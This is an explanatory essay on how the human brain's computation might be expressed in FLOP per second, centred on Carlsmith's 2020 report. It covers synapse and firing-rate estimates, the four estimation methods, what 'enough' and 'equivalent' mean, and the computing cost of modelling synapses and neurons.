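# What It Means to Match the Brain's Computation, and Whether FLOP per Second Measures It

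## What is being compared: brains, computers and FLOP per second

Engineers rate computers by how much arithmetic they can do in a second, usually in floating point operations per second, or FLOP/s. One operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. People have long tried to rate the human brain in a similar way. The mathematician John von Neumann gave an estimate in bits per second in a book published posthumously in 1958. Many more estimates followed from the 1980s on, often from people who hoped to predict when machines would have enough computing power to do what humans do.

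Estimates of the brain's computation range from about 10^12 operations per second (a one followed by twelve zeros) to 10^43. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle reached the low figure in 1989 by estimating the computing needed to do the work of the retina and scaling it up to the whole brain. The high figure comes from a 2008 roadmap for brain simulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and is the computing needed to track the random behaviour of every molecule in a brain. Merkle estimated what it takes to do the brain's job, while the high end of Sandberg and Bostrom's table is for copying the brain's insides in the finest detail. Much of the spread in the literature comes from differences like this in what is being estimated.

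### What a FLOP per second measures

A computer stores a floating point number in a form like scientific notation, with some significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. One FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOP is an amount, like a litre, and FLOP/s is a rate, like litres per second. Many writers confuse the two, partly because "FLOPS" with a capital S usually means the rate.

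Training a program can take far more computation than running it. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture. Training it, which means adjusting its internal numbers by running it repeatedly on examples, took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times more. A graphics chip that sustained 10^14 FLOP/s, roughly the rating of the $10,000 chip Carlsmith had in mind, would classify a picture in a tenth of a millisecond and need a little over a day to repeat the training. Figures for the brain are nearly always rates for running the finished system, and they leave out the computation needed to produce it.

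The amount of work in one FLOP depends on precision, the number of bits used to store each number. Computers use 64, 32, 16 or fewer bits, and more bits let them distinguish closer values. The standard ranking of supercomputers uses 64-bit arithmetic, while most AI work runs at 16 bits or below. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) lists about 4 × 10^12 operations per joule of electricity for Nvidia's B200 chip at 16 bits, and ten times as many at 4 bits. Both are the manufacturer's peak figures, which count multiplications by zero that the chip skips. For real workloads, Sharma assumes only 10^12 per joule. A machine that reaches 10^15 FLOP/s at one precision may therefore fall well short of that at a higher precision.

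Besides doing arithmetic, a computer has to store its numbers and bring them to the arithmetic units in time, or the units sit idle. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses, about as many as the largest estimates for a human brain, on 27 ordinary processors. Storing the strengths of all those connections would have taken about 10,000 terabytes of memory, which he did not have, so his program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them. Simulating one second took 50 days. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists memory capacity and the speed at which processors exchange data as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power.

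Some researchers have therefore tried a different unit for the brain. Traversed edges per second, or TEPS, measures how fast a machine can follow the links of a large network, so it emphasizes moving data. *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, estimates the brain's speed at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The eight supercomputers it compared achieved one to two billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, they would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The group says it has not investigated whether brains share this ratio, and there is no obvious reason why they should, since it reflects how engineers designed eight machines.

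Carlsmith assumes that memory, bandwidth and other resources are available in adequate but not absurd amounts, and asks only how much arithmetic is needed. This isolates one quantity, but as he acknowledges, his estimates don't show which actual computers could match the brain.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and roughly as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a cell body, a set of branching extensions called dendrites that mostly receive signals, and one long extension, the axon, that carries signals away. The far end of the axon splits into many tips. Each tip lies very close to another cell, usually to one of its dendrites, at a meeting point called a synapse. An average neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses.

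Pumps and channels in the neuron's outer membrane maintain a small voltage between the inside and the outside, called the membrane potential. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, certain channels open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. At most synapses, the spike does not cross to the next cell but lets calcium into the tip of the axon. The calcium can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which drift across the narrow gap and bind to receptors on the next cell. The receptors cause channels in that cell to open, which shifts its membrane potential slightly. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most estimates of the brain's computing power count these events.

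Some synapses shift the next cell's voltage a lot and others hardly at all, and the shift can go in either direction. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected effect in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the recent activity of the cells on both sides of the synapse, a process called synaptic plasticity that contributes to learning and memory. The term "weight" is also used in AI, where the weights of an artificial neural network are stored numbers that the program multiplies by its inputs.

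This sketch leaves out a good deal. Neurons also release substances that act on whole groups of cells at once, and some pass current to each other directly. Non-neuronal cells called glia may do more than maintenance. How much of this matters for what a brain can do is an open question, even for a small worm. *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had the map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues could report models that reproduce specific behaviours of the worm, but not the whole animal.

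### The standard multiplication

The most common way to estimate the brain's computation is to multiply its number of synapses by the number of spikes each one receives per second.

Most estimates put the human brain's synapses between 10^14 and 10^15. The average firing rate is less certain. Neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second in short bursts, and several early authors used 100 as their average, but recordings from living brains usually show rates between 0.01 and 10. These recordings may overestimate the average, because older methods tended to pick out the busiest cells and miss the silent ones. Spikes also use energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He estimated a rate of 0.16 for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, or 0.94 when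 he chose every input to minimize the energy needed per spike. Carlsmith gives these energy arguments the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The multiplication then goes as follows.

- Low end: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10^13 spikes through synapses per second.
- High end: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike per second = 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

Other estimates of the average firing rate would change the result. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, which relies on animal data, gives mean rates of 1.5 to 4 spikes per second, and the top of that range would raise the high end to 4 × 10^15. Several of Carlsmith's experts used rates of up to 10, which would raise the original high end tenfold. Firing rates are measurable, so better recordings could in principle narrow these disagreements.

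The multiplication gives a number of events per second. Brains do not do floating point arithmetic, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out, so every FLOP/s figure for a brain relies on a conversion. The simplest conversion counts each event as one FLOP, on the grounds that a spike's immediate effect is to add a synaptic weight to a membrane potential, and one addition is one FLOP. This turns 10^13 to 10^15 events per second into the same number of FLOP/s, which makes the conversion easy to miss.

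Other estimates convert synaptic events into FLOP differently. Robert Freitas, writing in 1996, started from 10^14 events per second, treated each as one bit, packed the bits into the 64-bit words of a supercomputer and arrived at about 10^12 FLOP/s. Ray Kurzweil, setting an upper bound in 2005, allowed 1,000 calculations per event to cover interactions inside the dendrites and arrived at 10^19. The two conversion rates, 1/64 of a FLOP per event and 1,000 FLOP per event, reflect views about how much of what happens at a synapse matters, not measurements.

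The estimate also depends on what counts as an event. The standard product counts only spikes that arrive at a synapse. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second for the same brain. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) instead estimates the brain's peak rate. It allows 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP each time a neuron fires and assumes that neurons fire as fast as the recovery time after a spike permits, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. For 86 billion neurons, that gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Since Lennie's energy budget rules out an average firing rate anywhere near that high, the result is an upper limit that no living brain approaches. It may still be a fair comparison with a computer chip, whose advertised FLOP/s is also a peak.

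### Enough, least and equivalent

Even when people agree on the translation, a sentence such as "the brain is worth 10^15 FLOP/s" could answer any of three questions, and those who argue over the number are often answering different ones.

The easiest question to state is whether 10^15 FLOP/s would be *sufficient* for a computer with the right software to do what the brain does. "What the brain does" here means performing tasks, or producing outputs from inputs as well as a person would, by any method. One of Carlsmith's examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it. The machine need not be conscious or work like a brain inside. The question also sets aside how to find the software, which may be very hard.

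Carlsmith uses an analogy to explain how the brain bears on this question. Someone wants to build a bridge over the local river and wonders whether they have enough bricks. A bridge already crosses the river, so they can study it. If it contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge.

An amount of computation that is enough to match the brain may be far more than the minimum needed. One working example shows that an amount is enough, but showing that nothing less would do requires ruling out every more efficient design, including those nobody has thought of. Studies of the brain's mechanisms therefore tend to yield upper bounds on the minimum, and it is a mistake to read such a figure as a threshold that machines must cross before they can match people. The bound would be close to the minimum only if the brain were itself close to the best possible design. Paul Christiano,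 a computer scientist who advised on Carlsmith's report, expected that the brain does at least some tasks in a way that is nearly as efficient as possible and uses most of its resources. Carlsmith records the suggestion without investigating it. If it is right, we can learn much more about the minimum from studying the brain than an upper bound.

The third question is what single amount of FLOP/s is *equivalent* to the brain. If the old bridge is steel, one can ask how many bricks would make a bridge that carries the same traffic, but "how many bricks is this steel bridge?" has no answer until somebody says what the comparison is for. Carlsmith thinks the brain's "equivalent" has the same problem, and distinguishes several things people may mean by it. The word is still useful. Sharma divides the world's computing capacity by 10^16 FLOP/s to express it in brain-equivalents, warns that the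 result could be off by a factor of ten either way, and adds that the unit is a yardstick, not a claim that this much hardware would reproduce a human mind.

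## Carlsmith's 2020 report and the four meanings of brain FLOP per second

The fullest attempt to put a FLOP/s figure on the brain is Carlsmith's September 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI systems might be able to do what people can do. Forecasters such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had tried to answer that question by projecting when computer hardware would reach the brain's level. The obvious objection is that hardware does nothing without software. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra instead wanted a brain figure as one input to an estimate of how much computation it would take to train a capable system.

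Carlsmith's background is in philosophy, and he warns that he is not an expert in neuroscience, computer science or physics. He consulted more than 30 experts and published notes from the conversations. He did not rigorously try to get a representative sample, and he suspected that his way of finding experts favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

### What counts as enough

Carlsmith looks for an amount of FLOP/s that would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do. Besides the programming problem, his examples are reviewing a randomly chosen submission to the journal *Nature* within a week, as well as an average reviewer would, and solving a new set of problems from the Putnam mathematics competition perfectly within six hours. The tasks need time limits to imply a rate of computation, because a slow computer with enough memory could do all of them eventually.

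Carlsmith has a generic human brain in mind, so the machine need not match the best human at every task, such as Einstein at physics. Human brains differ in size by up to a factor of two, but Carlsmith ignores this because his estimates are so rough. If a task needs hands or eyes, only the brain's part of it counts.

Carlsmith assumes that memory and bandwidth never run short, but this assumption needs a limit. A computer with unlimited memory could store the right response to every possible input in a table and look it up, which would require almost no FLOP/s. Carlsmith excludes such cases as unrealistic, but he concedes that less extreme trades of memory for arithmetic might also complicate the question. Strictly, then, the minimum FLOP/s needed to do what the brain does depends on how much memory the computer has.

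### The four methods and the conclusions

Carlsmith considers four ways of getting from the brain to a number.

- The mechanistic method is to estimate the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it can do.
- The functional method is to find a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, and scale the cost of that job up to the whole brain.
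- The limit method is to combine the brain's energy supply with the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit, and so derive a ceiling.
- The communication method is to estimate how fast the brain moves information around, and infer how much computation would go with it.

Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight. He explains the reasoning behind it in a shorter piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). A process inside a cell can matter to a task only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right for every cell that matters would therefore match the brain's performance, even if it left out most of what happens inside the cells.

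The computation required for such a model has several parts. The standard multiplication gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s in total. The model must also compute when each neuron fires. A very simple rule, applied every 10 milliseconds, takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe the currents through a neuron's membrane, take about a million if the program solves them every tenth of a millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, the total is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith allows up to 10^17 FLOP/s for learning. His best guess is that the brain's other signalling mechanisms add little, because each is slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant than ordinary spikes.

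The matching ranges do not come from independent calculations. Carlsmith started from one FLOP for each spike through a synapse, then noticed that multiplying by 100 would cover many of the more complicated models. He describes his choices of low and high values as "neither principled nor fully independent".

A much higher estimate comes from a 2020 study in which Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. They needed a network so large that running one for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight on its own, because the network had to predict the neuron's voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and a smaller one might be adequate.

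Much of the disagreement among Carlsmith's experts was about where the burden of proof lies. Some want evidence before they add anything to a simple model that has had some success, while others want evidence before they leave out any of the cell's complexity. Existing instruments cannot provide the evidence either group wants, because they cannot record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once. As a result, nobody knows exactly what a neuron in a living brain does with its inputs. Carlsmith therefore separates how people should do neuroscience from how they should bet on its eventual results, and addresses only the second.

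Carlsmith discusses the communication method briefly. Paul Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 across longer distances. Nvidia's V100, a graphics chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, moves 10^12 and 3 × 10^11 bytes per second over the corresponding distances. If the brain is no better than the chip at moving information, perhaps it is no better at computing either, which would mean 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check these estimates and puts little weight on them.

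Carlsmith finds it plausible, based on mechanistic estimates, that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain. He finds the arguments that this range is too high stronger than the arguments that it is too low. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%.

Hardware on this scale already existed in 2020. A V100 cost about $10,000, and the Fugaku supercomputer in Japan, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, cost about $1 billion. Carlsmith did not conclude that machines would soon match people, because the data and computation needed to train the right system could remain unavailable long after the hardware to run it was on sale.

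### Bricks, steel and mortar

Carlsmith words his conclusions in terms of "enough" for the reason the bridge analogy illustrates. The old bridge shows that a certain number of bricks is enough, but not whether fewer would do. To picture the minimum for the brain, he imagines superintelligent aliens told to reproduce human abilities using as few FLOP/s as possible. We could not learn directly from neuroscience how few they would need, however much of it we knew.

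The brain is more like the steel bridge. The mechanistic method tries to estimate how many FLOP per second would do the same job as the brain's biological mechanisms, much as one might estimate how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel.

Carlsmith extends the analogy to explain a flaw in the simplest version of the limit method. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and you learn that the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. If they built it of brick, 100,000 bricks must be enough to match it. But steel that replaces one brick might need only a trace of mortar, so matching a steel bridge could take far more than 100,000 bricks.

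At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. An ordinary FLOP on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, erasing at least eight bits, so a computer with the same power could do at most about 10^21 FLOP/s. This limit may not apply to the brain, because the brain does not do floating point arithmetic and, in theory, a system can carry out complicated computations while erasing very few bits.

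Several physicists and computer scientists told Carlsmith that the ceiling very probably holds anyway, mainly because the brain's parts use far more energy than the theoretical minimum on each useful step. He found this persuasive, but it is a judgement about how the brain works and does not follow from the physical limit. He therefore leaves some probability above 10^21 FLOP per second, even though the arithmetic might seem to rule that out.

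### What the brain uses and what the task needs

Even a perfect measurement of the brain's activity during a task would not show how much computation the task requires. Carlsmith's example is multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head. Numbers in that format have about seven significant digits, so suppose the calculation takes five minutes. On his figures, the brain's synapses receive between 3 × 10^15 and 3 × 10^17 spikes in that time. Most of those spikes have nothing to do with the multiplication, but even if only one in a thousand did, the person would have used more than 10^12 spikes on a calculation that takes a computer one FLOP.

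Board games raise a similar problem. The effort people put into noughts and crosses, draughts, chess and Go probably has no simple relation to the FLOP/s that programs have needed to match human players. Carlsmith answers that evolution did not shape the brain for long multiplication or Go, and that recognising a predator or food is a fairer test of what the brain can do. Vision is therefore the natural place to try the functional method.

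The calculation starts with EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as people do, using about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The network also makes mistakes that people do not, and Carlsmith guesses, for his middle case, that one as dependable as a person would need a hundred times more, or 10^12 FLOP/s. He also guesses that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the capacity of the visual cortex, which holds perhaps 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. Recognition would then use 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's capacity, which gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain. Other guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

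Carlsmith admits that he made up the inputs, but he worries more that the share of the visual cortex may not be a real quantity. He compares it with the question "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?", a variant of one suggested by his colleague Nick Beckstead. He doubts that it is sensible to answer that the fraction is hard to pin down but must be at least a millionth, even though a wheelbarrow does move loads. The difficulty is that there may be no such fraction, rather than that the fraction is smaller.

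Comparing the networks and the brain to a wheelbarrow and a leg is somewhat unfair to the networks. A wheelbarrow looks nothing like a leg inside, but networks trained only to classify pictures detect some of the same features as the visual cortex and were among the best available predictors of how its neurons respond. Carlsmith therefore still treats the estimate as weak evidence that his upper figure of 10^17 FLOP per second is not far too low.

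The retina raises a related problem, because people can describe its job in more than one way. Moravec assumed its job was to detect edges and motion. He allowed 100 calculations for each detection, ten times a second, for each of a million output fibres, and got 10^9 calculations per second. Estimates based on neural networks trained to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells range from 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the same tissue. Moravec left out things the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, while the networks may do more than the rest of the brain needs from the eye. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 10,000, and better recordings would not close the gap unless researchers also decided which job to match.

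Carlsmith's figure is a minimum that has to cover every task the brain can do, so the most demanding task sets it. Tasks the brain does very inefficiently, such as multiplication, make no difference. Christiano expects that the brain does some tasks almost as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. If he is right, this minimum may be close to the computation the brain actually does, because one such task is enough to raise it that far. His expectation depends on including a broad enough range of tasks and requiring similarly useful performance on every input the brain might meet.

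Both halves of the claim are open to doubt. It is unclear, for example, whether any task uses most of the brain. The cerebellum contains about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet doctors have described a few people who were born without a cerebellum and whose intelligence was only mildly affected. Other researchers dispute some of these reports. Carlsmith replies that the cerebellum accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass and less than a tenth of its energy use, and that neurosurgery or calligraphy may well depend on it. He would also be surprised if evolution had kept large parts that use a lot of energy but that no task needed.

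The doubt about optimal methods seems more serious. Evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch, had to fit its plan into a small genome, and had to build with slow, unreliable parts. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, perhaps because the brain uses many noisy cells to do what one reliable component could do. This doesn't refute Christiano, whose argument needs only one task on which the brain does well. But even if the brain has a near-perfect method for some task, the method would be near-perfect for neurons. It would still have to be converted into additions and multiplications, and the steps that are easiest for neurons may not be easiest for a machine.

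### What "equivalent" could mean

When Carlsmith began, he thought there might be an accepted meaning of "the brain's FLOP/s" that he had not come across. By the end he thought this much less likely, and he wrote an appendix on the various things people might mean. Sharma likewise says that the question of how much computation a brain does has "no canonical answer", and gives this as the reason that estimates in the literature range from 10^15 to 10^17.

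The appendix groups the possible meanings under four headings: task performance alone, task performance in a brain-like way, task performance by a system that some process could find, and other analogies with engineered computers. For each, Carlsmith asks whether it picks out a single number without arbitrary choices, and whether that number is useful for predicting AI. He also applies a test suggested by Christiano. A definition of the brain's FLOP/s should also work on a machine whose FLOP/s we know, so applying it to a V100 GPU should give about 10^14.

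### Task performance alone

The simplest meaning is the minimum FLOP/s needed to perform the brain's tasks by any method. Carlsmith thinks Moravec and Kurzweil may have meant this, though their wording is unclear.

Apart from the question of memory, this definition does pick out one number. But we can't find that number by studying the brain, since estimating the minimum would require a theory of the most efficient possible algorithms. The definition can also fail to recover the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s, because the chip may be running a badly written program whose job could be done with far less computation. And the number would be a poor guide to when machines will match the brain. The task is impossible until that much hardware exists, but the wait for the software after that could be short or very long.

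### Performing the tasks as a brain does

If the machine must also work like a brain internally, we don't need a theory of ideal algorithms, and neuroscience becomes directly relevant. But someone has to specify how brain-like the machine must be, and the FLOP per second estimate depends on that choice.

People often ask how much computing power it would take to simulate a brain, and the answer depends on how detailed the simulation is. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reported an informal poll at a workshop on copying brains into computers, where most participants seemed to think the necessary detail lay somewhere between a network of spiking neurons, at 10^18 FLOP/s, and a model of the cell's chemistry, at 10^25. Zanichelli and colleagues used an "illustrative moderately complex" model that divides each neuron into five compartments, and estimated that simulating a human brain would take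 a cluster close in capability to Colossus, xAI's supercomputer. They note that the estimate covers only the equations for neurons and synapses.

If a program needs to resemble the brain only slightly, the minimum FLOP/s again depends on how efficient an algorithm can be. For example, a program could divide its work between two halves as the brain's hemispheres do, but do everything within each half in the most efficient way possible, with nothing resembling a neuron. If that doesn't count as brain-like, one has to say which further similarities are necessary. Carlsmith considers listing them, such as neuron-like units, brain-like wiring and realistic firing rates, but not individual ion channels. Such a list makes the question definite, but there is no particular reason to ask that version of it.

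A more principled idea is to ask for the FLOP/s needed to run the brain's own algorithm. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the steps it takes to solve it, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. Carlsmith's main question concerns only the problem, while this question would concern the steps. But the brain has steps at many scales, from regions exchanging signals down to channels opening in a membrane. If we choose the finest scale, it is unclear whether ion channels belong to the algorithm or to the machinery that runs it. For a V100, the finest scale would mean imitating every transistor, which would take some 200,000 times more FLOP/s than the chip performs. If we choose the coarsest scale, the program with two efficient halves qualifies again.

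Beckstead proposed a stricter rule, under which every state of the algorithm, and every step between states, must correspond to one in the brain. This excludes the two efficient halves, since their inner workings would match nothing in the brain. Carlsmith thinks something close to this rule might work. The rule still leaves open how exact the match has to be and which operations are so basic that they need no counterpart.

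Carlsmith chose one definition, which he admitted was somewhat arbitrary and vague, and gave probabilities for it. Under this definition, a model of the brain must have a unit for each neuron and a connection for each synapse, and these must play roughly the same role in performing tasks as the originals. The brain's FLOP/s are the fewest needed to run such a model, assuming the hardware can skip operations involving zeros.

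| FLOP/s needed to run the model | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| below 10^13 | about 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% |
| above 10^21 | about 5% |

The median is around 10^15 FLOP per second for models with a unit for every neuron. Carlsmith's main conclusion, that 10^15 is more likely than not enough, allows any method. The two are consistent because dropping the requirement of a unit for every neuron cannot raise the minimum.

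Later papers have used the figure in both senses and in others. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* gives 10^15 FLOP/s as Carlsmith's estimate for brain-like competence achieved in a brain-like way, which is close to the definition behind the table. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites him for the claim that the brain "does the equivalent of" 10^15 FLOP/s, although he says repeatedly that he is not estimating an equivalent.

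### A system that somebody could find

For predicting AI, the programs people will manage to produce matter more than the programs that are possible. One could therefore ask how many FLOP/s a system would use if it were found by a particular process, such as training like that used in machine learning today, a search like evolution, or design by an engineer as skilled as evolution. Carlsmith prefers to ask how many FLOP/s the first human-built systems that can do the tasks will use.

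That version picks out a real machine, but only in hindsight, and the number would depend on budgets, data and research fashions as well as on the brain. Estimating it in advance requires knowing what kinds of training produce what kinds of ability, and recordings from neurons do not help much with that. The compute used by existing AI systems is better evidence, which makes the functional method the most relevant of Carlsmith's four. The versions that appeal to evolution make neuroscience relevant again, but they are hard to define, and neuroscientists do not normally think in those terms, so he could hardly ask his experts for a figure.

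### Rating the brain like a machine

If we rate the brain as engineers rate a chip, by counting its operations per second, the result depends on which steps from input to output the analyst treats as basic. The brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it sends spikes through synapses, and the philosopher Paul Thagard, who counted proteins as processors, arrived at 10^21 calculations per second. To justify counting one kind of event and convert the count into FLOP/s, one has to say how many FLOP reproduce the event and why a machine made of such reproductions would perform the brain's tasks. This is the mechanistic method again, with the same uncertainty about how brain-like the machine has to be.

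Estimating how many FLOP/s the brain literally performs also requires a model. When a synapse adds its effect to a neuron's voltage, one might say that the brain performs an addition. But other processes do not correspond to a single arithmetic operation, and imitating them may take several FLOP each. An estimate that leaves them out is useless for judging hardware, and including them requires modeling them.

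Carlsmith finds it more promising to compare the brain to a computer of unfamiliar design running programs by someone of unknown skill. To rate the computer rather than the programmer, he uses the FLOP/s needed to do the most demanding useful task that an ideal programmer could make it do. A V100's rating is 10^14 FLOP/s, because no program can get more arithmetic out of the chip. Inefficient programs therefore don't distort the rating, and neither would the brain's poor performance at multiplication.

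It is hard to say what programming a brain would mean. If it means talking to people and giving them things to read, the result depends on how well brains learn that way. If it includes adjusting synapses directly, one needs a rule that separates reprogramming a brain from rebuilding it as a different device. Carlsmith thinks a reasonably precise rule may be possible, but he did not try to write one. The resulting figure would also cover tasks much harder than those people usually mean by human-level performance, since no actual brain has had an ideal programmer.

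## One signal at one synapse: from analog chemistry to digital operations

Most estimates of the brain's FLOP/s start from one spike arriving at one synapse, where most of the difficulties of converting brain activity to FLOP already appear. The spike may not release any neurotransmitter. If it does, the resulting shift in the next cell's voltage is usually far too small to make the cell fire, and it fades as it spreads along the dendrite and merges with the shifts from other synapses. The number of FLOP required depends on how much of this process a model has to reproduce.

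### What the synapse costs

The simplest model, which is behind the standard multiplication, counts one FLOP for adding the synapse's weight to the next cell's voltage. Some writers also count a multiplication, because AI programs multiply each input by a weight before adding it. Carlsmith answers that a spike is either there or not, so the multiplication is always by one or zero. The inputs in an AI program are more like firing rates, and a neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so two FLOP per rate is fewer than two per spike.

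Counting a spike as one addition treats the voltage shift as instantaneous. In a real cell the channels stay open for a while, and the synaptic conductance, or how easily current flows through them, rises and decays. This can matter because the effects of two spikes a few milliseconds apart overlap and add up. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, in a 2010 estimate that Carlsmith discusses, allowed at least 40 FLOP per spike for a response lasting 20 milliseconds. Including learning and firing decisions, he put the whole brain at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s or more. Carlsmith was not sure how Sarpeshkar arrived at 40, but two operations in each of twenty one-millisecond steps would give that number.

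A program may not need this many operations for every spike. If the conductances at many synapses decay at the same rate, their sum decays at that rate too. The program can then keep one running total for the neuron, add a weight to it whenever a spike arrives, and multiply it by a fixed factor every millisecond. The multiplications take 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^14 FLOP/s for a brain of 10^11 neurons, however many spikes there are. Two of Carlsmith's experts also thought models could summarise conductances fairly easily or leave them out.

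This shortcut fails for NMDA receptors, whose channels also respond to the voltage around them, so the effect of a spike depends on what neighbouring synapses have just done. Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer network to predict their detailed model of a single cortical neuron. When they removed the NMDA currents from that model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Much of the 10^21 FLOP/s that their work implies for the brain therefore comes from one kind of receptor.

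The signal also travels along the dendrite, where a branch can respond out of proportion to its inputs when several arrive together. A model may therefore need to apply a nonlinear rule to each branch's subtotal before adding the subtotals. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that the branching shape limits how much computation this adds. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes one FLOP and each nonlinear rule takes ten. Without branches, adding the inputs and applying one rule takes 1,010 FLOP. Ten branches with a rule each raise the total to 1,120, and even a branch for every input would raise it to only about eleven times the unbranched total.

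The comparison assumes that the program processes all 1,000 inputs at every step. If each synapse receives one spike per second, the whole cell receives an average of only one per millisecond. A program that recomputes 100 branches every millisecond would then use 1,000 FLOP on the branches and one on the spike. Amodei's argument holds for programs that update every synapse at every step, but it supports the low estimates much less, because they count only arriving spikes.

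### What the neuron costs

The same mismatch arises in calculating whether the neuron fires. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) compares common neuron models by how many of 20 firing patterns they can reproduce and how many FLOP they need per simulated millisecond. Each model consists of equations for how fast the neuron's state changes. At each time step, the program calculates the rate of change, multiplies it by the length of the step and adds the result to the current state.

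The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is the model that takes the least computation. Its voltage drifts back towards a resting level, inputs push it up or down, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a fixed threshold. Simulating one millisecond takes four arithmetic operations and a comparison. Izhikevich thought this one of the worst models to use in a simulation because it cannot produce bursts of spikes or a threshold that depends on recent activity. His own model adds a second variable that slows the neuron down after activity. With suitable settings, it reproduces all 20 patterns using 13 FLOP per millisecond.

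The Hodgkin-Huxley model has four equations, which describe a neuron's voltage and the channels that let sodium and potassium through. Because it traces the shape of every spike, it needs time steps of about a tenth of a millisecond. Each step takes about 120 FLOP, assuming only ten for an exponential, so simulating a millisecond takes about 1,200. The model's parameters correspond to things a biologist can measure, which Izhikevich considered its main advantage.

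The table gives the totals for these choices, using 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second, 10^11 neurons and, in the last row, 8,000 synapses per neuron. The synapse rows and neuron rows cover separate computations, and a full model needs one row of each kind.

| What the program computes | Cost | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One addition per spike through a synapse | 1 FLOP per event | 10^13 to 10^15 |
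| A 20-millisecond conductance response per spike | 40 FLOP per event | 4 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^16 |
| An integrate-and-fire neuron | 5 FLOP per millisecond | 5 × 10^14 |
| Izhikevich's neuron | 13 FLOP per millisecond | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron | 1,200 FLOP per millisecond | 1.2 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations at every synapse | 1,200 FLOP per millisecond | 10^21 |

Synapses often do not account for most of the computation, even though they outnumber neurons by thousands to one, because a synapse requires computation only when a spike arrives, while the program updates each neuron at least a thousand times per second. On these figures, a neuron receives between 100 and 10,000 spikes per second. Dividing the FLOP used to update the neuron among those spikes adds 1.3 to 130 FLOP per spike for Izhikevich's model and 120 to 12,000 for Hodgkin-Huxley.

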